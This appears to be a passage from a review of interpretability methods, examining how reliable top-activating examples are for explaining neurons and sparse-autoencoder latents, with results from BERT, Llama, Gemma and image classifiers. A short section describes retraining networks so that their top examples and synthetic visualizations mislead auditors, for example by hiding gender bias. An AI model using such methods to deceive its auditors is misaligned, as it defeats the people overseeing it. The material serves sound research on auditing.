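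With a long tail, the proportional fall can also differ between strong and weak activations. Paraphrases should keep most of the activation if the strongest activations come from passages that are entirely about coffee, but lose most of it if they come from a rare turn of phrase. The normal formula can therefore be badly wrong. When Linden applied it to 34 untreated people in the long lower tail of a physical health survey, it predicted a 3.4-point improvement, but they improved by 8.3 points.

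In at least one SAE, the strongest activations were the most stable when the text was paraphrased. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a public Gemma 2 9B SAE in which each latent has its own learned threshold for firing. They took 9,174 cases where a latent was active on a text, grouped them by how far the score was above the threshold, and measured the same latents on paraphrases.

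| Average distance above threshold, original | Average on paraphrase | Share that dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.34 | 62% |
| 0.37 | −0.02 | 48% |
| 0.94 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 2.13 | 1.68 | 11% |
| 4.70 | 3.95 | 4% |
| 16.46 | 15.50 | 2% |

The average activation fell in every group, but in the strongest group its distance above the threshold shrank by only 6%. The groups pool latents whose activations are on very different scales, so a single latent might not follow this pattern.

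Huang and colleagues also derive the chance of dropping out. If a latent's score is *m* above the threshold, and paraphrasing changes that distance by a normally distributed amount with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

P(drops out) = Φ((−*m* − *μ*) / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If increases and decreases were equally likely, *μ* would be 0 and no more than half the latents would drop out, even right at the threshold. The observed 62% means that the average change near the threshold was downward. Part of that could come from paraphrasing itself, if it lowers activations generally.

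A TopK SAE largely rules out that explanation, because whenever one latent leaves the top *k*, another replaces it. In a TopK SAE with *k* = 128 trained on GPT-2, the latents nearest the cutoff still dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

### How often do latents fire on similar texts?

Tian and colleagues tested how often thousands of latents fire on new texts that resemble those that activated them before. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts, each containing the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They marked the activating tokens and asked for new texts that kept what the excerpts had in common and varied in the same ways. They did not include an explanation of the latent in the prompt. In early trials, automated explanations had made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some explanations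 were too general. They defined a latent's sensitivity as the share of ten new texts on which it fires at all.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. For SAEs trained on the model Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller SAEs of seven designs. The result for the large SAEs held after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire.

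They then checked whether the new texts were bad imitations. Human annotators saw several real excerpts for a latent and one further text, without knowing its source. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of 24 other real excerpts. They rated only one of the 62 as "unrelated", but rated all 16 texts written for a different latent as unrelated or only weakly related. Of the new texts, 3.1% shared a run of five or more tokens with a real excerpt, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real excerpts, so they weren't copies either.

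Given these results, poor imitation probably doesn't explain most of the misses. But annotators can only judge similarities they notice. If they overlooked the keyboards, a text about coffee alone would look the same to them and still fail.

The averages probably make the SAEs look better than they are, because of the filter on shortened excerpts. Shortening removes context, so the filter was already a second test. It excluded 51% of the latents examined even in the 65,000-latent SAEs, so the published scores describe latents that had proved fairly stable.

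Huang and colleagues disagree with Tian and colleagues about the role of SAE size. Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and varied the total number of latents separately from the number allowed to be active. Raising the number active from 32 to 128 cut the share of rarer latents that survived a paraphrase from 0.65 to 0.50, while the total number made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found that the total number did matter, and that sensitivity was higher in SAEs with more latents active.

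The conflict may be partly due to the choice of starting examples. Huang and colleagues started from every latent active on a text, including latents barely above the cutoff, which are more numerous when the active set is larger. Tian and colleagues started mostly from top examples. The two studies' SAEs also differed greatly in size. When Huang and colleagues compared SAEs of 16,384 and 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 9B, with 64 active in both, the larger did slightly worse (0.65 against 0.67).

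### How much of the shortfall is regression?

Every miss in a network is real in the sense that the latent did not respond to that text. It is useful to distinguish the drop in activation that any change of wording would cause from a larger drop on a particular kind of input.

In a rough model, regression to the mean could alone account for the average shortfall. Suppose a latent fires when a normally distributed score is more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, which happens on one token in 1,000. The ten strongest of two million tokens then average 4.6 standard deviations above the mean.

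| Correlation between original and new text | Average score on new text | Share that fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 58% |

A correlation of about 0.8 would reproduce the result for the million-latent SAEs. Nobody has measured the real correlation for these texts, so the model shows only that regression to the mean alone could explain the average.

The spread between latents is harder to explain this way. If every latent fired on each new text with a probability of 0.85, about 13 of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores would fire on half or fewer of their ten texts, and almost certainly none would fire on two or fewer. In fact, 82 fired on half or fewer, and 23 of those fired on two or fewer. Some latents therefore seem to have much larger gaps than others. Part of the excess may come from the test, since one query produced all ten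 texts for a latent and they could share a flaw. Eight of the 23 never fired, and three of those may have failed because the new texts opened with the words meant to activate the latent, leaving no context before them.

Giving the same latents two second tests can separate the loss expected on any retest from a loss specific to one test. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, did this on Gemma 3 27B with latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In the deepest layer tested, these latents failed to fire on an English paraphrase 7.3% of the time and on Serbian versions 30.1% of the time. Because the selection favored English and Russian, Karne treats the size of that gap as an upper bound.

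Serbian is written in two alphabets, which allows a fairer comparison. The same latents missed 25.6% of sentences in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% in Cyrillic, although the two versions matched letter for letter. Selection favored neither version, so regression to the mean can't easily explain the nine-point difference.

### What does a fall say about the explanation?

A fall on retest does not by itself show that an explanation is false. Activations will fall for any unit whose two measures correlate imperfectly, even if its explanation is exactly right. If "mentions coffee" is correct, paraphrases of the top examples should still activate the latent well above its usual level, but less than the originals did. A fair test compares the paraphrases' average activation with *r* times the original average. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* reviews several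 correction formulas that use the same principle, shrinking the first value toward the mean according to the correlation.

A fall to exactly the predicted average can have more than one explanation. In the normal example, an average of 1.87 could mean that every paraphrase lost 30% of its activation, or that 30% of the paraphrases fell to the mean and the rest lost nothing. The second pattern would suggest that the latent responds to something specific that some paraphrases removed, perhaps the word "espresso". To check this, the researcher would have to compare the paraphrases that fell to the mean with those that didn't. Huang and colleagues note that some rare latents may encode this sort of detail, and such a latent is working properly when it doesn't activate on a paraphrase that leaves the detail out.

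## Can top examples give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to?

Paraphrasing a passage changes its wording but leaves it the same kind of text. A stricter test is to find a unit's top examples in a different corpus. The new examples may have nothing in common with the old ones, which leaves the researcher unsure what the unit responds to.

### The BERT study

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) coined the term "interpretability illusion" for this kind of failure. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into vectors. For each sentence, they took one vector of 768 numbers from the final layer and treated each number as a neuron. They then sorted each corpus separately by activation.

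Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of the three corpora for which they quote examples:

| Corpus | Sentences | Top examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Report an event, starting with its date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

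The fourth corpus was a random selection from Wikipedia. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have concluded that neuron 221 detects questions about songs. Testing that conclusion on new Quora questions would probably have confirmed it.

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, counting any property that several sentences in a set shared. Each set contained the top examples of a randomly chosen neuron, the top examples of a random direction (a weighted sum of all 768 neurons with weights drawn at random), or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random.

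| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 | 5.1 |

Neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the corpora, so neuron 221 was typical. That average is based on few cases, since each corpus supplied only five to eight of the neuron sets.

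The corpus also affected whether there was a pattern. For neurons and random directions combined, both annotators found a pattern in 42 of the 46 sets from Quora and Wikipedia, but in only 5 of the 12 from novels.

### Why a random direction can look meaningful

Two of the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues give concern BERT's vector space. Each corpus fills its own region of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. Sentences with similar meanings also sit close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be neighbors and to share a topic.

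Top examples can share a theme that the ranking does not measure, as happens when towns are ranked by latitude. The ten northernmost towns in Europe are mostly Norwegian, and the ten northernmost in Africa are Tunisian, but latitude does not measure whether a town is Norwegian or Tunisian. Ranking towns along any other compass bearing would also produce lists with themes.

To test the second cause, they compared how similar a direction's top examples were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbors in the corpus. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions where annotators had found a pattern. This difference was clear overall (*p* = 0.0004) but less clear within each of the two Wikipedia corpora (*p* = 0.09 and 0.06).

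A few extreme sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The second most frequent question, a top example for 40 neurons, was also about songs, which makes the apparent meaning of neuron 221 look less surprising. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted after the team removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

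The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. The annotators' averages ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per set.

Merging the corpora would not have solved the problem. When the team compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of comparisons, every top example from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top example from the other, so a merged top-ten list would have shown only one of the two patterns.

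The result for random directions matters most, because it changes what a pattern is evidence for. Annotators found patterns in 80% of neuron sets and 82% of random-direction sets. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds that a set came from a neuron rather than a random direction by 0.80/0.82, or 0.98, which leaves them almost unchanged. Against random sentences, the same pattern multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.14, or nearly 6. A pattern is thus good evidence that somebody sorted the sentences by a direction in BERT's vector space, but no evidence that the direction is one that BERT itself uses. (The samples are small. A real difference of about 20 percentage points either way between neurons and random directions would be compatible with these counts.)

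BERT does seem to have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five equal bins by activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from bin to bin. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends found in one corpus did not hold in all four.

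### Do latents avoid the illusion?

The neurons' failure to beat random directions fits the theory behind sparse autoencoders, which is that networks do not store one feature per neuron. Latents might do better than neurons. When Templeton and colleagues inspected random samples of 50 of each, the neurons seemed much less interpretable.

At least one latent has kept its apparent meaning in a second corpus. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to track hallucination (a model making unsupported statements). The latent's top examples in 10,000 samples from a collection of chatbot conversations fitted the same description.

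Latents can also look meaningful for reasons unrelated to anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, explanations of the resulting latents scored about as well as those of latents from the trained model. But the latents from the randomized models were simpler and tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a latent's explanation score can also change considerably with the corpus, even between two general collections of web text.

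### The coffee latent that fired on coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public tools to try to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope, a set of SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Each latent came with an automated explanation, or label.

The basic results supported the labels. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on a passage about espresso in English, German and Japanese. On 16 test sentences, its activation was higher the more closely the sentence concerned coffee. When the researchers raised its activation, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of its normal answer, a margarita. Latents for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also matched their labels.

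Other latents did not:

| Label, shortened | Layer | Behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| References to coffee | 29 | Fired on the fragment "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffeeshop" |
| The word "Morocco" | 18 | Also fired on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | Also fired on "exposure" in a sentence about photography |
| Climate change and its impacts | 15 | Active on 97% of all tokens |

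The coffin latent did not fire on the English passage about espresso, because "coffee" is a single token for the model and the fragment "coff" never appears. Its label still had some basis. When Ronge and colleagues raised the latent's activation far enough, the model named coffee as its favorite drink. When they lowered it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin".

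Some latents' activations depended on context in ways their labels did not indicate. One latent was labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but the word "coffee" alone did not activate it. It fired mainly on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison". Another, labeled as responding to topics related to coffee, fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The layer 18 latent described above was the least sensitive to context, and fired on "coffee" even at the end of a string of nonsense words.

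The labels were also poor at distinguishing similar latents. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "latte art" for café culture, and measured all five latents on every list. Only two of the five lists activated the intended latent most strongly. That may be partly due to the test, since short phrases give a latent little context to respond to.

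It's not clear how many of these failures come from selecting on activation. The team tested the labels on their own short texts and did not go back to each latent's top examples. Those examples may have been unrepresentative, or the labeling model may have misread them. Selection is the more likely cause for the climate latent, because a few strong examples could hardly describe a unit that is active on nearly every token.

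Top examples can also mislead because some latents respond far more strongly to the marker that opens every text than to any word. One latent labeled "monetary values and financial information" reached an activation of 156 on that marker, so its true top examples are the openings of documents, whatever those documents are about.

The study does not show how common bad labels are. Ronge and colleagues chose their cases by hand, from a model with more than 150 latents whose labels mention coffee, and they say they lacked the resources to study a representative sample. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern if people want to rely on latents for safety.

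### Units that respond to an absence

A second corpus or a few well-chosen test sentences can expose mistakes like these. Another kind of mistake can survive any number of top examples. Suppose the coffee latent's activation is

*a* = max(0, coffee − tea)

where each word stands for 1 if the passage mentions that drink and 0 otherwise. The latent fires on passages that mention coffee but not tea. Its top examples will all mention coffee, and "mentions coffee" will seem to explain them perfectly. None of them will mention tea, but a reader has no reason to notice that, because most passages about coffee don't mention tea anyway. If 5% of them do, then 20 randomly chosen coffee passages would all be free of tea 36% of the time.

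Reading 200 top examples would help only someone who already suspected that tea affects the unit and knew how often tea appears in coffee passages generally. The selection rule has removed every passage that contains tea, so other readers would have no reason to think of it.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases in image classifiers. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron by combining a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept with some other source of positive input. SAE latents can have the same structure, since an SAE's encoder can also assign negative weights.

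To see whether trained networks use this mechanism, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit near the end of three classifiers. They pasted a small square patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The patches were either random or those that had given the unit its highest or lowest activations. They identified the lowest from the values before the network sets negative numbers to zero.

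| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches cut the average activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. The random patches cover just as much of the image and look just as out of place, so neither effect can explain the difference. The images were still strong examples of whatever the unit responds to, yet a patch in the corner suppressed most of the activation.

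The numbers show that something in the patches suppresses the units, but not what it is, so Hesse and colleagues looked at the patches themselves. In three examples, a unit that responded to one class was suppressed by a similar class. For instance, a unit that helps recognize border collies responded negatively to Leonbergers, another dog breed. This makes sense for a classifier that has to tell many breeds apart, but three examples are not enough to show how often units work this way.

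Overlooking absences can cause practical problems. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colorful patch beside it. A standard correction discouraged the model from treating the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. The model still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy, and it recognized only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. Correcting for both the presence and the absence of the patch raised the figure to 43%.

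To interpret a unit, they suggest looking at the inputs with the lowest activations as well as the highest. The values must come from before the step that turns negatives into zeros, because afterward an input that suppresses the unit looks the same as an irrelevant one. So far the evidence is from image models, and nobody has shown how common such units are among the latents of language models.

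### Networks built to mislead

Someone who controls a network can also choose what its top examples show. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. One part of the training objective changed which images most activated its units, and the other kept the network's outputs the same.

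One attack lowered the activations of the original top ten images for every unit in a layer. In the units shown, other images took nearly all of the top places, usually from different classes, while the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A second attack pushed pictures of goldfish to the top, and many units in the layer then had some goldfish among their top ten images, or only goldfish. The order of the other images changed much less. Goldfish really did activate those units most, but the top examples gave little information about how the units responded to everything else.

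In a third attack, aimed at audits, Nanfack and colleagues made men and women more evenly represented among the top images for 200 units that respond to people. The classifier's gender bias hardly changed, but an auditor who judged the network by its top examples would have thought it fairer than before.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, made a related method produce misleading images. The method starts from random noise instead of natural examples and adjusts the pixels until the image activates a unit as strongly as possible. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural photo or one of these synthetic images, and switches the unit's behavior accordingly. One such unit responded to feathers in photos, but the method produced a picture of a donut for it. Adding the circuit to every unit of the last layer reduced accuracy only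 from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also prove a limit that does not depend on tampering. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, *f*_max and *f*_min, and exactly which inputs produce them. Guessing the midpoint for every other input can never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues show that no method of prediction can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any unit, there is another with the same extremes at the same inputs for which

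largest error ≥ (*f*_max − *f*_min) / 2

The proof concerns the worst case, so a prediction might fail badly on one strange input and still do well on ordinary text. Real top examples also include more than a single maximum. The proof therefore shows only that top examples cannot rule out very different behavior elsewhere unless we know more about the unit, not that they usually mislead. The attacks required deliberate changes to a network, so they matter more to an auditor who receives a model from someone else than to a researcher who trained it.

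### Are top examples good enough for forming hypotheses?

A common reply is that top examples only need to suggest what a unit might do, and other tests can settle whether it does. Geirhos and colleagues take this view of synthetic images, which they recommend "for exploratory but not for confirmatory use cases". Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers have also described automated labels as hypotheses. Some methods now include such tests. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model proposes several explanations of a latent, tests them against the SAE and revises them.

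The reply is reasonable, since some hypotheses from top examples turn out to be right, as with the layer 18 coffee latent, and a random sample would rarely contain any active examples of a rare latent. But it applies only if somebody tests the hypotheses, and the BERT study shows that some tests are too easy. Fresh sentences from the same corpus will tend to repeat the same illusion. Asking whether the top examples share a clear theme is no better, because the top examples of random directions also share one, which is why researchers can use random directions as a control. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, proposes the stricter standard that an interpretation should predict what happens on data that keeps the supposed mechanism but breaks other patterns that used to accompany it. A sentence about a funeral was enough to test the coffin latent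 in this way.

An explanation can also be tested by writing new text from it alone and seeing whether the unit fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases where published or baseline explanations failed this test. One latent was labeled as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. Texts written to fit a narrower explanation, the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. The other latent was explained as responding to third-person singular verbs, but the actual trigger seemed to be the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper chose these cases to showcase its own method, so they can't be used to estimate how often labels fail. In both cases, the wrong explanation sounded plausible but was far too broad.

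Testing can reject a bad hypothesis but doesn't generate new ones. For the latent that tea suppresses, new passages about coffee would probably support the hypothesis "mentions coffee", because few of them would mention tea. A researcher would have to look at coffee passages where the latent fires weakly or not at all to discover that tea suppresses it.

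## What do the weaker activations add?

Weak activations can show what suppresses a unit. They could also account for much of what the unit does, even if each one matters little, because most units respond weakly far more often than strongly. Some may come from a different kind of input, which would never appear among the top examples.

### How much of the effect comes from the strongest inputs?

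Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron's activation to 0, recorded how the network's output changed on each of 50,000 images, and repeated this for every neuron. A neuron's impact on an image *x* is

*I*(*x*) = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

where the loss is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Each change compares the network with and without the neuron, as a share of the network's total over all images. *Top Impact* is the share of a neuron's total impact that comes from the fraction *β* of images with the highest activations:

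TI(*β*) = Σ |*I*(*x*)| over the top *β* of images / Σ |*I*(*x*)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(*β*) would equal *β*. On average, the top 0.2% of images carried 1.52% of a neuron's total effect, the top 10% carried 31.42%, and the top half carried 77.46%. Subtracting these figures from one another gives the share for each band:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total effect | Effect per image (average = 1) |
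|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom 50% | 22.5% | 0.5 |

An image in the top 0.2% mattered about 17 times as much as one in the bottom half, but the bottom half had 250 times as many images, so it mattered more in total. MILAN, an automated method, writes explanations from a neuron's top 15 images, which account for 0.26% of the effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 12% of the effect in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

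The measure uses absolute values, so it counts small accidental changes along with useful ones, and the accidental changes may add up over tens of thousands of images. The percentages also don't apply to latents. The coffee latent is already zero on 99.99% of passages, and setting it to zero there changes nothing, so the whole effect comes from its 100 active passages. The comparable question for a latent is how the effect divides among its active inputs.

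### Do different ranges respond to different things?

Some neurons respond to different things at weaker activations than at strong ones. In ResNet-50, neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing scenes at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An explanation based on its top examples would miss the dogs. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different types at different strengths. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, so that a single formula can include both the snow and the dogs.

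La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had already tried labeling each range separately. They grouped a unit's nonzero activations into five clusters by strength. For each cluster, they searched for the combination of up to three annotated concepts that best matched the parts of the images where those activations occurred.

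In ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, 93% of the weakest clusters got a nearly meaningless label, such as "black or blue or grey", compared with 37% of the next weakest, 1% of the middle clusters and none of the two strongest. La Rosa and colleagues call these activations unspecialized, because the same labels appeared in every cluster of an untrained network. In DenseNet-161, where the units they studied could take negative values, 95% of the middle clusters, which were near zero, got unspecialized labels, compared with 5% at each extreme. This suggests that activations near zero are the uninformative ones, and that strongly negative values can be as specific as strongly positive ones.

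When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts at different activation levels. One unit's response changed from windmills to closets to amusement parks across its activation range. Earlier work, which looked only at the highest activations, had found unrelated concepts in 31% of units. Part of the increase arises because five labels per unit offer more chances for a mismatch than one. La Rosa and colleagues also caution that judging whether concepts are unrelated is subjective.

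They also tested whether the network uses the weaker ranges. Masking the weakest cluster changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and masking any of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, so even activations without a meaningful label affected the output. But masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, about as much as masking a whole cluster, so each strong activation matters much more than each weak one.

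Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They recorded neurons near the end of Llama 3.2 3B on news stories from four categories. Within each category, a neuron's activations were roughly normally distributed, and for many neurons the average differed between categories. One neuron was associated mainly with business news, but its activations on those stories were near the middle of its range. The stories that activated it most strongly were about technology topics such as Oracle's database sales, so someone who read only the top examples might have called it a technology neuron.

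To test whether these ranges matter, they tried to make the model fail on one category while leaving the others intact. They defined a category's range as its average activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. They set the chosen neurons to zero either on every input or only when the activation fell within the range. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and data | Target category, all inputs | Target category, range only | Other categories, all inputs | Other categories, range only |
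|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |

Masking by range did as much damage to the target category and less to the others. The paper also reports a similar advantage for SAE latents. Still, in Llama the other categories lost 48 to 66 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that categories overlap little. The ranges are wide enough that if two categories have equally spread activations with averages 2 standard deviations apart, 69% of the second category's activations fall within the first's range.

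Intermediate activations can also reveal a bias that top examples do not show. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* demonstrates this with a classifier for squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images that most activated the "square" output were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. Of six images drawn at random from those with a "square" output near zero, three were other shapes on the left, where the model had learned to associate position with squares.

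Six images alone are weak evidence, but the method also worked on photos of celebrities, where the task was to identify blond hair and only 1% of the training photos showed blond men. Clustering all the photos had not revealed any useful groups, but clustering only those with intermediate outputs produced a group of blond people with short hair and other features associated with men. Retraining the last layer on a balanced selection from these clusters raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 48% to 86%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

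These were output units, and the classifier is least certain when their activations are near zero, so difficult cases tend to fall there. Hidden units have no such point, and the study leaves hidden layers to future work.

### Are weak activations just noise?

Researchers disagree about whether weak activations of sparse autoencoder latents mean much, and the main evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues. They chose four latents with straightforward explanations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each. The top grade meant the explanation cleanly identified the text, and the next meant it was only loosely related to the text or fitted something nearby. The strongest activations all fitted the explanations well, but the fit worsened as activations weakened. At low activations, the bridge latent also responded to other bridges,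 monuments and tourist attractions.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant, or the latent might respond weakly to related ideas. In either case, weak activations would carry information. They would be closer to noise if they came from interference between overlapping directions, or from an autoencoder that separates features imperfectly. The explanation of the latent could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. The grades can't distinguish between these possibilities.

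Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about the weaker activations. They expected very weak activations to mean little, and found that rounding them down to zero could improve specificity without substantially increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They also wrote that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most.

Two commentaries interpret the same results less favorably. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is falsely reassuring, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the latent is active. *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* argues that only activations above a rough cutoff can be trusted, and that few are that strong.

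Reconstruction error is a poor test of whether weak activations matter. Removing an activation of size *f* adds roughly *f*² to the squared error, so removing one activation of 10 adds as much error as removing a hundred activations of 1. A threshold can therefore discard most of a latent's activations with little increase in the error.

Weak activations could also matter in combination. Suppose a later unit fires when the activations of the bridge latent and a positive-sentiment latent sum to more than 5. If each latent has an activation of 3 on a cheerful travel review, the later unit fires. A threshold of 4 would set both activations to zero, and the later unit would not fire. Someone who understood the bridge latent only at high activations could not explain why the later unit fired on the review. This example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often such cases occur.

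Researchers handle weak activations in opposite ways. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only activations above a threshold, and describes the threshold as a trade-off between how many interpretable latents remain and how interpretable they are. It also warns that a shared threshold may be unfair to a design that combines activations from several layers. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a framework for statistical tests on text, by default records only whether a latent was active, on the grounds that activation strength is not well understood. This avoids interpreting activation strength but gives the weakest activations the same weight as the strongest.

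Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried removing weak activations during training. One latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, shows why. It fired inside Python documentation in the top 70% of its active range, but on many kinds of text unrelated to code in the bottom 30%. They trained coders similar to SAEs in which every active latent has an activation of exactly 1, and compared them with ordinary coders.

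On average, the binary latents were at least as interpretable as the ordinary ones, but this advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired. Some of the binary coder's latents fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, with no interpretable pattern. No latent in the ordinary coder fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information the weak activations used to carry had moved into these frequent latents. If so, the weak activations were useful, and removing them only moved the interpretability problem to other latents.

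The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The binary coders also harmed the model's predictions more when substituted for the original component, but they had lost both the weak activations and the differences among strong ones, so either loss could be responsible. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary latents remained more interpretable even after weighting, with scores of 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another.

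### What happens to a correlation when the range is cut?

Leaving out the weaker activations also changes the apparent strength of relationships. Suppose a researcher wants to know how closely a unit's activation *a* tracks some outcome *y*, such as the probability that the model's next word is "coffee". Both are standardized, and a linear model holds:

*y* = 0.6*a* + *e*

The noise *e* has a standard deviation of 0.8 and is independent of *a*. The correlation across all the data is then 0.6. Selecting on *a* changes how much *a* varies but leaves the noise alone, so the noise accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation in *y*. If *u* is the standard deviation of *a* in the selected sample divided by its standard deviation in the full data, the correlation in the sample is

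*r*_S = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Statisticians call this range restriction. For a normally distributed activation, it gives:

| Inputs kept | *u* | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| Top 5% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| Either middle bin of four equal bins | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Top 5% and bottom 5% together | 2.10 | 0.84 | 0.6 |

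A researcher who looked only at the top 5% would see a correlation of 0.27 and might conclude that the unit has little to do with the outcome, while one who compared the two extremes would see 0.84. But the slope is the same in every row, so a given change in activation goes with the same average change in the outcome.

The slope is therefore the better quantity to compare across ranges, provided that the relationship is linear. If the outcome levels off at high activations, the slope in the top 5% will also be lower, which is a real finding about the unit. Selecting on the outcome instead of the activation would also distort the slope.

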